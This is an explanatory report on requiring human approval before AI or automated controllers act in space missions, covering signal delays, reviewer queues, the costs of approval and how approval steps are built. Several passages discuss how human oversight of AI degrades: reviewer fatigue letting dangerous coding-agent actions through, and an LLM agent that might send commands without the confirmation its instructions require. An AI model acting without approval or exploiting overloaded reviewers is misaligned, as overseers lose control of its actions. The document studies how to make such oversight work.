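# Human approval of AI control decisions in missions with short communication delay

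## What approval before execution means, and which delays count

Approval before execution means that a computer program proposes an action and a person has to agree before the machine carries it out. Spacecraft controllers, operators of remote robots and companies with driverless vehicles all use some version of it. When the person sits beside the machine, approval mainly takes attention. When the person is far away, the proposal also has to reach them, and they have to read it, think and send back an answer before it is too late to act. A radio signal takes a few thousandths of a second to reach a satellite in low orbit and return, and about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return. Whether approval is workable also depends heavily on the kind of decision and on delays other than signal travel time.

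### Where a person can stand in a control loop

Any controller, from a thermostat to a neural network, works in a loop. It takes a measurement, chooses an action based on it, acts, and measures again. In engineering, the state is the set of quantities that describe the situation, such as position and velocity, and the control law is the rule that turns measurements into actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect reward, use the terms observation and policy instead. Hobbs and Li (2023) match the two vocabularies term by term in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. Because the parts correspond, the same description of where a person fits in the loop can apply to both an ordinary autopilot and a learned controller.

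Hobbs and Li, writing at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describe three positions for the human. With a human in the loop, the program takes no action until a person has approved it. With a human on the loop, the program acts by itself while a person receives status updates, gives guidance and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the program observes and acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions. Hobbs and Li think approval suits discrete actions with long gaps between decisions, such as planning a trajectory. They prefer a human on the loop where human decisions may come too slowly and not every decision needs approval, and a human out of the loop where regular communication is impossible. This advice comes from a primer and has not been tested by experiment, but it is a sensible place to start.

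Their account of the human in the loop also requires that actions come slowly enough for both the person and the program to have current information about the system's state, and for the person to evaluate the recommendation. Delay can therefore undermine approval in two ways. The answer may arrive too late to be useful, or it may arrive in time but rest on a stale state, meaning that the system has changed since the sensors measured it. The person has then formally approved the action, but on the basis of a situation that no longer exists.

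Mavrakis, Law and Shum use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, where they count NASA's AutoNav as an example. AutoNav is software that lets a spacecraft or rover adjust its own path. Planners on Earth set the goals, and updates go back to them for validation. Nobody approves each change of path beforehand, so in Hobbs and Li's terms the human is on the loop at most. The stricter sense is the useful one for questions about delay, because a machine loses time to signal delay only if it must wait for an answer.

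A program, as well as a person, can check a controller's commands before they reach the actuators. Engineers sometimes use a simple, checkable program to block or change unsafe commands, which they call run-time assurance. Because the program runs on the vehicle, it needs no radio link.

### Consent, veto and silence

Human-factors specialists in aviation make much the same distinction, between management by consent and management by exception. Management by consent is approval by a human in the loop. The automation works towards goals the pilots have given it but needs their explicit agreement before it starts a new phase of flight or a critical procedure. The Airbus A320, for instance, does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Management by exception is one form of supervision by a human on the loop. The automation acts unless someone objects,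 as when a flight management computer follows a stored route from start to finish.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale that grades automation in ten levels, from none to complete. The line between approval and veto falls between levels five and six. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. These can feel nearly identical when someone is at the desk and the link is quick, but if nobody answers, the computer acts only at level six.

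Distance widens the gap between requiring approval and allowing a veto. Suppose a lunar rover announces a move and allows two seconds for objections from Earth. No objection can arrive in time, because the signal's round trip alone takes longer than that. The rover nominally allows a veto, but in effect it operates at level seven, where the computer acts and then informs the human. At level five, the same distance would only make the rover wait for approval. That wait may be dangerous, since a vehicle may be safer if it can avoid a collision without permission.

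In *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human-factors design standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Read strictly, this is level four on the scale, one level below automation that executes an action once a human approves it. The difference between the two levels matters in a cockpit, because a pilot who accepts a suggestion then performs the action by hand. There is almost no difference with a distant spacecraft, because an operator who accepts a suggestion has to send a command for the spacecraft's computer to execute.

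The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects to the scale itself. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* argues that a single line from human control to computer autonomy wrongly implies that more of one means less of the other. It proposes two separate dimensions so that designers can aim for a lot of both. Approval is a fair illustration, since a highly automated robot may plan and carry out a repair without any help while a person keeps full power to refuse the plan. Shneiderman also describes a refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens from 2000, which splits automation into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and executing. Approval falls between deciding and executing. The machine may still have done all the acquiring and analysing, in which case the approver sees only the information it has gathered.

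### Approving a plan and steering by hand

In teleoperation, the more familiar form of remote control, a person continuously steers a distant machine. The operator is part of the fast control loop because each joystick movement depends on seeing or feeling the result of the last one, so the delay recurs with every correction. When a person instead approves a plan, the machine closes that loop locally with its own sensors, and the delay occurs once per decision. At lunar distance, a signal's round trip takes two and a half seconds. If a job there takes forty corrections and the operator waits to see the effect of each, the signals alone take more than a minute and a half. Approving one plan for the same job adds a single round trip.

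KONTUR-2, a German and Russian experiment, shows how fast the inner loop can be. Cosmonauts on the International Space Station moved robots on the ground with a joystick that pushed back against the hand. In *Force-Feedback Teleoperation of On-Ground Robots from the International Space Station*, Artigas, Riecke and colleagues give 1,000 cycles a second as the established rate for capturing contact with a hard surface. Their delay was only 20 to 30 milliseconds, but that spanned 20 to 30 cycles, and they needed a special controller to keep the system stable.

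Longer delays soon make direct steering awkward. According to *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, which describes research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, performance suffers once the delay passes a few hundred milliseconds, and round-trip delays of half a second to two seconds rule out direct force-reflecting control. *On-Orbit Operations Simulator for Workload Measurement during Telerobotic Training* (2020) treats 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of latency as enough to prevent direct teleoperation of the space station's arm from the ground. Direct control is sometimes possible with longer delays, though. In *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling* (2004), Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues kept a force-feedback link stable with a round-trip delay of about seven seconds and used it to put a peg in a hole on a Japanese test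 satellite.

Some designers avoid the problems of delay by having the robot run the fast control loop itself. eoPortal's *ISS Utilization* describes the Supvis-Justin experiment, in which an astronaut in orbit commanded a humanoid robot on Earth over a link with delays of up to ten seconds. Those delays ruled out real-time telepresence, so the astronaut was to send abstract commands for whole tasks. A delay of about one second allows operators to combine high-level commands with live supervision. Terry Fong of NASA's Ames Research Center told Davis (2015) that operators in his tests gave a rover high-level commands and still watched it live, so that they could spot trouble at once and switch to another mode of control. He noted that Mars rovers work from similar commands but without live intervention.

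The design analysis *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) divides the work of repair robots by delay and by how familiar the job is. Turyshev recommends that robots do routine part replacement autonomously once someone has approved the task plan, and that a person steer them through novel mechanical work, with collision avoidance and force limits on the robot itself. At the distance of geostationary orbit and beyond, he favours supervised autonomy over continuous joystick control. This does not count against approval at those distances, because a delay that ruins steering may hardly matter to someone reading a plan. The delay thresholds that engineers quote for teleoperation therefore do not apply to approval.

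### How long the messages take

The round-trip delay is the time a message takes to reach the other end plus the time the reply takes to return, excluding the time spent deciding. Its lower limit is twice the distance divided by the speed of light, or roughly 3 milliseconds for a satellite 400 km overhead. Turyshev gives about 0.24 seconds for geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on Earth, and about 2.56 seconds for the Moon. On a journey to Mars, the delay grows as the spacecraft gets farther from Earth. Mavrakis and colleagues put the one-way delay at 4 minutes after 90 days of travel and 22 minutes after 480 days, so a question and its answer would take between 8 and 44 minutes. They suggest making more of the decisions on board, with the crew checking what an AI recommends, so that approval does not have to wait for a reply from Earth.

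In low orbit, light time is a poor predictor of the delay operators experience, partly because of the route the signal takes. KONTUR-2 used a direct radio link between the station and the ground, and its delay of 20 to 30 milliseconds was close to the best achievable. But a direct link only works while the station is above the antenna's horizon, and this contact window, the period in which the two ends can exchange messages, lasts minutes. Relay satellites keep the link open for longer but lengthen the signal's route. ESA's *Communication setup for Interact Centaur experiment* (2015) describes one such route, on which an astronaut's joystick commands went from the station to relay satellites 36,000 km up, down to New Mexico, through Houston and across the Atlantic by cable to a rover in the Netherlands. Light needs about 0.3 seconds to cover that path of nearly 90,000 km, or 0.6 seconds there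 and back, but the actual two-way delay approached one second.

Computers at each end also add delay. In KONTUR-2, the video had to be compressed to fit through a narrow channel, and compressing and decompressing it caused an appreciable lag. A moving 3D model of the robot, drawn from a small stream of position data, reached the cosmonaut sooner. This matters for approval because the picture a reviewer finds most convincing may also be the oldest information on the screen.

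Processing on the ground can add more delay than everything else combined. In *Command and Telemetry Latency Effects on Operator Performance*, Currie and Rochlis studied control from Houston of a two-armed maintenance robot then awaiting launch to the space station. They report a maximum of 3.6 to 4.2 seconds between an operator's hand movement and the arm's movement, and about 3.1 seconds for the data to come back, most of that from processing inside Mission Control. The total is around seven seconds for a vehicle a few hundred kilometres up, more than twice the light time to the Moon and back. *On-Orbit Operations Simulator* assumes only 0.6 to 1.0 seconds for the round trip to the same station. That range resembles ESA's figure for a relay path, while Currie and Rochlis timed the whole chain from hand to arm and back, which is the figure needed to plan an approval step.

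The same caution applies to the Moon. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) describes a test between two institutions about 760 km apart, connected over the internet with a round trip of about 21 milliseconds. The researchers added delay to bring this to 3 seconds, slightly more than the time light takes to travel to the Moon and back. If a lunar mission passed its data through a control centre as slow as the one in Houston, the round trip would take longer than 3 seconds.

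| Link | Round-trip delay | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, 400 km overhead | about 0.003 s | light time only |
| Space station, direct radio link | 0.02–0.03 s | measured, Artigas and colleagues |
| Space station, relay satellites and cable | nearly 1 s | whole route, ESA |
| Space station robot, from Mission Control | about 7 s | sum of the two directions, Currie and Rochlis |
| ETS-VII satellite, 1999 | about 7 s | experiment, Imaida and colleagues |
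| Geostationary orbit | about 0.24 s | light time only, Turyshev |
| Moon | about 2.56 s | light time only, Turyshev |
| Moon, simulated in a test | 3 s | delay set by the researchers, *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* |
| On the way to Mars, day 90 | about 8 min | one-way figure doubled, Mavrakis and colleagues |
| On the way to Mars, day 480 | about 44 min | one-way figure doubled, Mavrakis and colleagues |

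Turyshev includes operational authorisation among the things that lengthen the delay in low orbit, but does not put a number on it. A better antenna will not shorten this delay, because it comes from waiting until somebody with the right to release a command is present, informed and willing. It is part of the approval cycle, which is the whole time from the machine's proposal to the arrival of the decision.

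### Short compared with what

Whether a delay is short depends on how it compares with the available time, not on its length in seconds alone. The available time runs from when a decision is needed to the last moment when acting on it still helps. A delay is short if it takes up little of that time and leaves enough for a person to review the proposal.

By this measure, the order of the table can reverse. A lunar orbiter with a course correction due in six hours can easily wait 2.56 seconds, and a plan that starts the next day can tolerate even 44 minutes. A car at 100 km/h covers about seven metres in a quarter of a second, and if a child steps into the road, the driver or the software may have about a second to brake. A remote reviewer would be too slow even with an instantaneous link, because reading the proposal takes longer than that.

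## How much time an approval takes and when it fits

An approval takes time at several stages between the machine's proposal and the arrival of the answer. Adding up these times shows whether the answer can arrive while it is still useful, and where an engineer could save time.

### The time condition

Suppose an AI on a spacecraft proposes a manoeuvre. The proposal takes a downlink time d to reach the ground. Computers there need a preparation time p to turn the data into something a person can read. The proposal then waits for a time w until a reviewer is free and the link is open. The review takes a time r, and the answer takes an uplink time u to travel back. Finally, the spacecraft's computer spends a time k checking that the approved action still suits the situation. If A is the available time, approval fits only when

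d + p + w + r + u + k ≤ A

Everything on the left except k belongs to the approval cycle.

Engineers who design spacecraft to survive faults use a more general form of this condition. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes a race in which detection, diagnosis, decision and response must all finish before the failure defeats the goal that the response protects. The paper expresses the result as a probability, which is more realistic than a yes or no. A leaking tank might empty in eight minutes or in twenty, so a ten-minute approval cycle would be fast enough in some cases and too slow in others.

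Somebody also has to estimate A, which Johnson and colleagues call the time to criticality. An estimate that is too long lets the failure do its damage while people are still deliberating, and one that is too short makes the system act before it needs to. The time also differs from one failure to the next, so a single figure for a whole vehicle would mean little. Analysts of NASA's Space Launch System rocket identified more than 16,000 ways for parts to fail, which they grouped into about 1,300 scenarios that could end a mission.

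Sometimes an action takes too long even without an approval step. After the explosion on Apollo 13, controllers believed that one fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. The crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data within that time, but the data transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went, while the crew asked questions and confirmed each step. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues think in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* that this exchange might have broken down with the round-trip delays of 5 to 14 seconds that they expect for future lunar surface missions. Their concern is plausible, because forty questions and answers with a 14-second delay each would add more than nine minutes, about half the available time. Approving a finished procedure would have added only one round trip, but controllers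 were still working the procedure out.

A single incident can also require decisions with very different deadlines. In 2013, a pump in one of the International Space Station's two cooling loops shut down. A flight controller immediately began to restart it, while others worked out which equipment to switch off before it overheated. The investigation then took 12 days and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module. Parisi and colleagues replayed the first two hours on paper as if the crew were on the way to Mars, with a 20-minute delay each way. They concluded that the crew would have to handle most of the immediate response alone, but that people on Earth could still help with analysis and planning. The 40-minute round trip would hardly have affected the 12-day decision to replace the pump module.

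### An AI on board and an AI on the ground

The time that approval adds depends on where the AI runs. An AI on board could act on sensor readings immediately. Requiring approval adds a full round trip, for the proposal to travel down and the answer to travel up, plus the time for the review.

When the AI is in the control centre, readings take d to reach it and its commands take u to reach the vehicle, whether or not a person reviews them. Approval adds only the time for the review and any preparation and waiting it requires. With approval, the total time from measurement to action is the same whether the AI is on board or in the control centre, but only an AI on board could avoid the signal delay by acting without approval.

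The following table applies this to an assumed 30-second review, with p, w and k set to zero. The delays come from published figures, and the other values are calculated.

| Vehicle | Round-trip delay | Approval adds, AI on board | Approval adds, AI on the ground | Review as a share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, through relay satellites | 1 s | 31 s | 30 s | 97% |
| Moon, light time only | 2.6 s | 32.6 s | 30 s | 92% |
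| Lunar surface, slowest link Parisi and colleagues expect | 14 s | 44 s | 30 s | 68% |
| Mars, longest delay | 40 min | 40.5 min | 30 s | 1% |

Out to the distance of the Moon, the reviewer's decision takes up most of the approval time. Halving the relay delay in low orbit would save half a second, while a clearer display that cut the decision from 30 seconds to 20 would save ten. At Mars, signal travel takes up nearly all the time, and a faster reviewer makes no practical difference. Signal travel and a 30-second review take equal time at about 4.5 million km, nearly twelve times the distance to the Moon.

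The table also shows that distance is not a reason to remove the reviewer from an AI on the ground. Removing the reviewer saves 30 seconds at any distance, because the signal delay remains. There may be other good reasons to do so, such as cost or the number of decisions.

### How far things move in the meantime

Even an answer that meets the deadline may be based on outdated measurements. Suppose a spacecraft near the Moon drifts towards another vehicle at 0.1 m/s, and a person on Earth takes 10 seconds to approve its next action. The measurements are 1.3 seconds old when they reach the reviewer. By the time the approval reaches the spacecraft, they are 12.6 seconds old, and the spacecraft has moved 1.26 m.

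The approved action must therefore still be right after the spacecraft has moved 1.26 m, or the spacecraft must correct it. The longest acceptable cycle is the tolerance divided by the speed. If a gripper has to close within 5 cm of its target, a speed of 0.1 m/s allows a cycle of half a second, which is less than the signal delay alone. At 3 mm/s, the spacecraft would move less than 4 cm during the cycle, so there would be time for approval, but the last 10 m of the approach would take almost an hour instead of 100 seconds.

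If the speed is steady, a computer can reduce the problem by predicting where the spacecraft will be when the answer arrives and showing the reviewer that position instead. Only the error in the prediction then matters. If the computer knows the speed to within 2%, that error is about 2.5 cm after 12.6 seconds. An unexpected acceleration is worse because its effect grows with the square of the time. A leaking thruster that accelerates the spacecraft at 1 mm/s² would move it an extra 8 cm in 12.6 seconds and 32 cm in twice that time.

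People's understanding of events also goes out of date. According to Parisi and colleagues, trials in mock missions on Earth showed that a crew and its mission control can quickly form different pictures of a changing situation when communication is delayed. They give two examples from the end of an Apollo 16 moonwalk. Controllers watching by video told one astronaut to secure loose straps on the other's tool harness before they snagged, and later stopped the crew from doing something that would have brought more dust into the cabin. With a delay of six seconds each way, controllers would have seen the scene six seconds late and their warning would have taken another six seconds to arrive, by which time the dust might have been inside.

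These warnings worked as vetoes, because the crew carried on until somebody objected. If the step had required approval, the crew would have waited 12 seconds plus the controllers' thinking time, but the dust would have stayed out.

### Waiting for a free reviewer

So far the reviewer has been free as soon as a proposal arrives. With many proposals, this stops being true. If λ proposals arrive per hour, each review takes r hours and there are n reviewers, then the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up is

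ρ = λ × r / n

This share, called the utilisation, must stay below 1. A single reviewer who needs 30 seconds per proposal can handle at most 120 an hour. If more arrive, the queue grows for as long as the excess lasts.

Trouble starts well before that limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from the mathematics of queues to people who check the output of AI systems. When proposals arrive at random moments and one reviewer, or one team working as a unit, deals with them in turn, the average wait is

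w = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + s²) / 2 × r

Here s is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average, so it measures how much they vary. It is 0 if every review takes equally long and may be 1 or more if most are short and a few are long. The next table shows the wait with one reviewer, an average review time of 30 seconds and s equal to 1.

| Utilisation | Proposals per hour | Average wait before review |
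|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 s |
| 70% | 84 | 70 s |
| 90% | 108 | 4.5 min |
| 95% | 114 | 9.5 min |

Increasing the load from 108 to 114 proposals an hour more than doubles the wait, because a reviewer cannot save up idle minutes for later. Proposals sometimes arrive in clusters by chance, and the reviewer needs spare time to clear each one. At 114 proposals an hour, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and has only three spare minutes an hour, so the next cluster often arrives before the last one has been cleared. A proposal from a satellite in low orbit would then wait longer for review than a signal takes to travel to and from a spacecraft 90 days into a journey to Mars.

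Signal delay, by contrast, takes up none of the reviewer's time. While one vehicle waits for an answer to arrive, the reviewer can deal with another. Researchers who study how many robots one person can manage call this number the fan-out. Its simplest formula, which Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, take from earlier work on ground robots, is

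fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance. For approval at Mars, one could count the 40 minutes of signal travel as neglect time. With 30-second reviews, the formula then gives a fan-out of 81. This is an upper limit that assumes perfectly timed proposals and a reviewer who never tires or loses track, but it shows that a long delay can leave one person free to serve many vehicles.

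Cummings and Mitchell showed that such ceilings can be far from practice. They added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula and measured both in a simulator where one person supervised four armed drones. Twelve people took part, most with military or piloting experience. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Operators took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with a drone once they had turned to it. A drone that had to queue while the operator dealt with another waited 35 seconds on average. The wait was by far the longest, at 263.7 seconds, when the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention.

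Including these waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of computer assistance. The smallest drop occurred with management by exception, where the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each kind of assistance, so the percentages are rough. The cause of the longest waits matters for approval because an explicit request should be easier to notice than a drone loitering in the wrong place. But a request cannot help if the operator is absorbed in something else. Operators who received suggestions for avoiding busy periods became so occupied with improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

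The same paper cites earlier studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queue above, that corresponds to 84 proposals an hour instead of 120. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) concludes from a review of the literature that as one person supervises more vehicles, each new one adds less to what the group achieves, and eventually the total appears to fall.

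Low average utilisation does not guarantee short waits, either. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements on a single robot to estimate the load on one operator who helps ten robots learn laboratory and household tasks. In the test-tube task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, so ten robots would occupy the operator for about 31% of the time. For the other three tasks, the estimate was between 8.5% and 24%. The paper notes that these averages set no limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait.

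A system's design can also create clusters of requests. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses a proposal called look-ahead assistance, in which a driverless car asks for help before it reaches a confusing stretch of road. A computer simulates many situations the car might meet there, a pool of people at a remote centre answers each one, and the car receives all the answers before it arrives. Asking early gives people more time to respond, but each request creates a large batch of work. If the computer generates 50 situations, each takes five seconds to answer and the car needs the answers in ten seconds, the centre needs 25 people at that moment and may need none a minute later. Daw and colleagues therefore base staffing on the probability that demand exceeds capacity. They conclude that a remote centre would still need far fewer people than putting a safety driver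 in every car would.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk level and period. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It can also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. Slowing the agents reduces λ, but this works only where the actions can wait, and no one can postpone a spacecraft fault until a reviewer is free.

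### Waiting for contact

A link may have a delay of only a few milliseconds and still be unavailable for most of the day. A satellite 400 km up circles the Earth in about 92 minutes. If it can talk to its operators for ten minutes of each orbit, a proposal made just after contact ends must wait 82 minutes, and the average wait for proposals made at random moments is about 37 minutes. With a single ground station, the average would be longer, because the Earth turns under the orbit and the satellite misses the station on several orbits in a row.

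A short review can delay the answer by a whole orbit if it begins near the end of a contact window. If the review takes 30 seconds, a proposal sent in the last half minute reaches the ground, but the answer is ready only after the satellite is out of range. A 15-minute discussion lasts longer than the pass, so the team has to wait for the next one to send its answer, even if it received the proposal in the first second of contact.

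Gaps in contact also create queues. If the satellite produces a proposal every four minutes, about 20 accumulate while it is out of contact, and all reach the ground when the window opens. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each would need the entire ten-minute window to answer them. If the proposals arrived evenly, the same reviewer would be busy only an eighth of the time.

For some vehicles, making contact is itself risky. Cummings and Mitchell mention underwater vehicles that must surface to communicate, for which waiting for an operator can be extremely hazardous. Requiring approval prolongs the danger by keeping the vehicle at the surface until the answer comes.

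If operators can predict gaps in communication, they can review a plan before a gap starts and approve all its steps together, as long as conditions do not change so much that the plan no longer fits. Hobbs and Li's advice to take the human out of the loop where regular communication is impossible may therefore give up human approval unnecessarily when gaps are predictable. An unexpected loss of contact is harder to handle because the machine cannot distinguish a broken link from a slow reviewer and needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes.

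### When approval is worth its cost

Even when approval fits into the available time, it may do more harm than good. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, and weighs these errors by their costs and by how common failures are. The same kind of reasoning gives a test for approval. Approval is worth having if

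b × c × h > C + (1 − b) × f × g

On the left, b is the chance that a proposal is bad, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad one, and h is the harm avoided by refusing it. On the right, C is the value lost by using the reviewer's time and making the machine wait, f is the chance that the reviewer wrongly refuses a good proposal, and g is the value lost by that refusal. The estimate of h must allow for what happens after a refusal. If the machine has no safe alternative, h may be small even when the proposal is very bad.

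In an invented example, 1% of proposals are bad, the reviewer catches half of them, and each one caught prevents $5 million of damage. Approval then saves $25,000 per proposal on average. The reviewer also wrongly refuses 2% of good proposals, at a loss of $50,000 each, which averages $990 per proposal. Waiting costs $10 a second, so a 30-second review plus the communication delay costs $326 at the Moon and $24,300 at Mars. Total costs are about $1,300 at the Moon, where approval is clearly worthwhile, and $25,290 at Mars, where they slightly exceed the benefit.

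If a bad proposal causes only $50,000 of damage, the benefit falls to $250. The wrong refusals alone cost more than that, so approval would lose money even with no communication delay. Johnson and colleagues make a related point about fault detectors, which can raise false alarms and so add new kinds of failure to the system they protect. A reviewer can likewise add a new kind of failure by refusing a necessary manoeuvre.

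The inequality also shows how long a review should take. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the last, and that some errors escape however long the reviewer looks. In their formula, the chance that an undetected error remains after a review of length r is

m(r) = m∞ + (m₀ − m∞) × e^(−κr)

where m₀ is the chance of an error before review, m∞ is the chance that remains after unlimited review, and κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors. Suppose that unlimited time would let the reviewer catch 80% of the bad proposals and that 30 seconds are enough to catch 50%. The formula then gives 69% for one minute and 78% for two.

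In the example, this makes approval worthwhile at Mars. A one-minute review raises the benefit from $25,000 to about $34,000 but adds only $300 to the cost of waiting, because nearly all of that cost comes from the signal delay. When the delay is long, rushing the reviewer therefore saves much less than it loses. There is more reason to keep the review brief when the delay is short, because the review then accounts for most of the cost.

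When proposals are queued, each extra second spent on one delays all those behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a rational reviewer under this pressure lets more proposals through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. This lowers c, so workload affects the quality of approval as well as its speed.

Fatigue may have the same effect. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and becomes less reliable with each one after that. A software filter decided which of 125 actions by a coding agent to send to the reviewer. When the filter sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. The advantage of sending fewer follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, which Turan did not test on people. The simulation still gives a reason not to treat c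 as a constant.

The person may also not answer at all. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) values a decision by its expected quality minus the harm done by waiting for it, averaged over the times at which the person might reply. Its strategies include asking a person and letting the program decide if no answer comes within five minutes. The program should take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the amount by which the person's decision would be better. This is no longer approval in the strict sense, because the program acts even if the person never answers.

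Under the model, if each further minute of waiting does the same harm and the person is equally likely to reply in any minute, a program that was right to ask for approval is still right to wait after an hour. The balance between waiting and acting changes when the harm from each further minute grows, as it does when a vehicle is approaching an obstacle, or when the person becomes less likely to reply.

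The program can also accept a drawback to get more time for a reply. Scerri and colleagues developed their model for software assistants that helped a research group in California with its daily business for more than six months. An assistant could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes while it waited for its user to reply. They found that postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the extra time is wasted if a reply is very unlikely and hardly needed if one is very likely. A spacecraft that can hold its position can also wait, though it uses fuel to do so, but a lander in its final descent cannot.

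## How an approval step is built into a control system

In a working system, the approval cycle involves several programs and at least one person. Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, describe a prototype that includes most of this cycle. At DLR, the German Aerospace Center, they connected three AI agents to a NASA simulator for small satellites. An agent is a program that pursues a task partly by calling other programs. Two of the agents use a large language model, software trained on text that can answer questions and draft plans.

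### One command from telemetry to report

An operator started the test by halving the efficiency of one simulated solar panel, and the battery began to drain. The telemetry agent, which compares the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground with fixed rules, raised an alarm when the battery voltage fell to 23.5 V, below a threshold of 24.0 V. The operator then asked a second agent, which handles procedures, for a diagnosis. It looked up the latest voltages, searched the satellite's operating documents and concluded that the panels were producing too little power. When the operator asked for a remedy, it proposed switching off a non-essential piece of equipment.

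The operator's dashboard showed the proposal as an exact command, with the switch number, its new setting and the reason for the change. It would help to add the expected effect, such as how much more slowly the battery should drain. The operator could judge that prediction before approving the command and compare it with the telemetry afterwards.

Software can reject many bad proposals before a person spends time on them. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), a University of Toronto thesis about putting a language model in charge of a spacecraft, describes checks at three levels. One program tests whether each value in a command is within an acceptable range. Another simulates the whole sequence of commands to predict the state it would leave the spacecraft in. The flight software monitors the spacecraft and reacts at once if, for example, a part overheats. In a system with approval, the range test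 and the simulation can run before the operator sees a proposal, and the simulation can supply its expected effect.

The DLR dashboard has two buttons, Confirm and Reject. An operator who wants a different command has to ask for one in the chat window. Some systems might let the operator edit the proposal directly. This saves a round of discussion, but the edited command is new, so it has to go through the software checks again.

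An approved command needs proof that it comes from someone entitled to send it. A digital signature can provide this, and it also exposes any change to the command after approval. For the most dangerous commands, one person's approval may not be enough. In the proposal for orbital data centres, Turyshev recommends that two people or two separate authorities control actions such as taking a spacecraft out of orbit, cutting power to a large area or changing the firmware of a whole cluster.

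In the DLR prototype, the agent itself sends the command after the operator clicks Confirm. Its standing instructions require this confirmation, but they are a weak safeguard if nothing else enforces the rule, because a language model can fail to follow instructions. In a safer design, the program that sends commands would block any command without a matching approval, whatever the agent does.

The vehicle should then check that the conditions behind the approval still hold before it acts and reports back. If the battery has recovered, switching off the equipment would interrupt its work for nothing. In the test, the ground software returned a code showing only that it had accepted the request. Later telemetry proved that the satellite had obeyed, since the switch was off and the battery was draining more slowly.

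Campanelli and Hiebl demonstrated the process on this one fault and left success rates to future work. The diagnosis is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent's recorded reasoning refers to "the recently simulated panel degradation", a clue that no real fault would provide. The people running the test knew the right answer too, and a wrong click would have done no harm. A simulation like this can show that the software stops and waits for a person, but not how carefully operators read such requests when a real satellite is at stake, or late in a night shift after a hundred correct proposals.

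### When an approval expires

The procedure agent waits indefinitely for a click and then sends the command. On a real spacecraft, an approval should have an expiry time, after which the vehicle no longer accepts it. Otherwise, a command that spent an hour in a queue could take effect in a situation the operator never saw.

Engineers can calculate the expiry time from how fast the situation changes. The lunar spacecraft in the earlier example has a gripper that must close within 5 cm of its target. At a drift of 3 mm/s, a measurement stays accurate enough for about 17 seconds. If the approval reaches the spacecraft 12.6 seconds after the measurement, the spacecraft has about four seconds left to act. The clock has to start at the measurement. If it started when the operator clicked, the approval would appear fresh even though the data behind it were already more than 11 seconds old.

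A time limit on an approval only roughly tracks whether anything important has changed. Where the vehicle can measure the relevant conditions, the approval can depend on them instead. For example, an approval to switch off equipment might hold only while the battery is below 24.0 V and the equipment is still on. Such an approval can remain valid through a long delay, but can lapse within a second if either condition stops being true. A time limit is still useful in case something changes that the sensors do not detect.

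### What happens when no answer comes

Designers also have to decide what the machine does if nobody replies. It can hold, retreat to a safer state or proceed.

Holding works if the machine can stop without making things worse. For maintenance robots, Turyshev requires that the part remain firmly gripped and electrically safe if a step fails. A spacecraft near another one cannot simply stop, because their orbits make them drift relative to each other, but it can wait on a suitable path. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes closed elliptical paths around another spacecraft that take no fuel to maintain and do not lead to a collision.

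Retreating makes sense when the present state is getting worse. Many spacecraft have a safe mode, in which they turn their solar panels to the Sun and try to restore contact with the ground. Safe mode protects the spacecraft but usually stops its useful work, so a short break in communication should not trigger it. Because nobody approves the retreat at the time, operators need to approve it in advance, preferably together with the plan that might require it.

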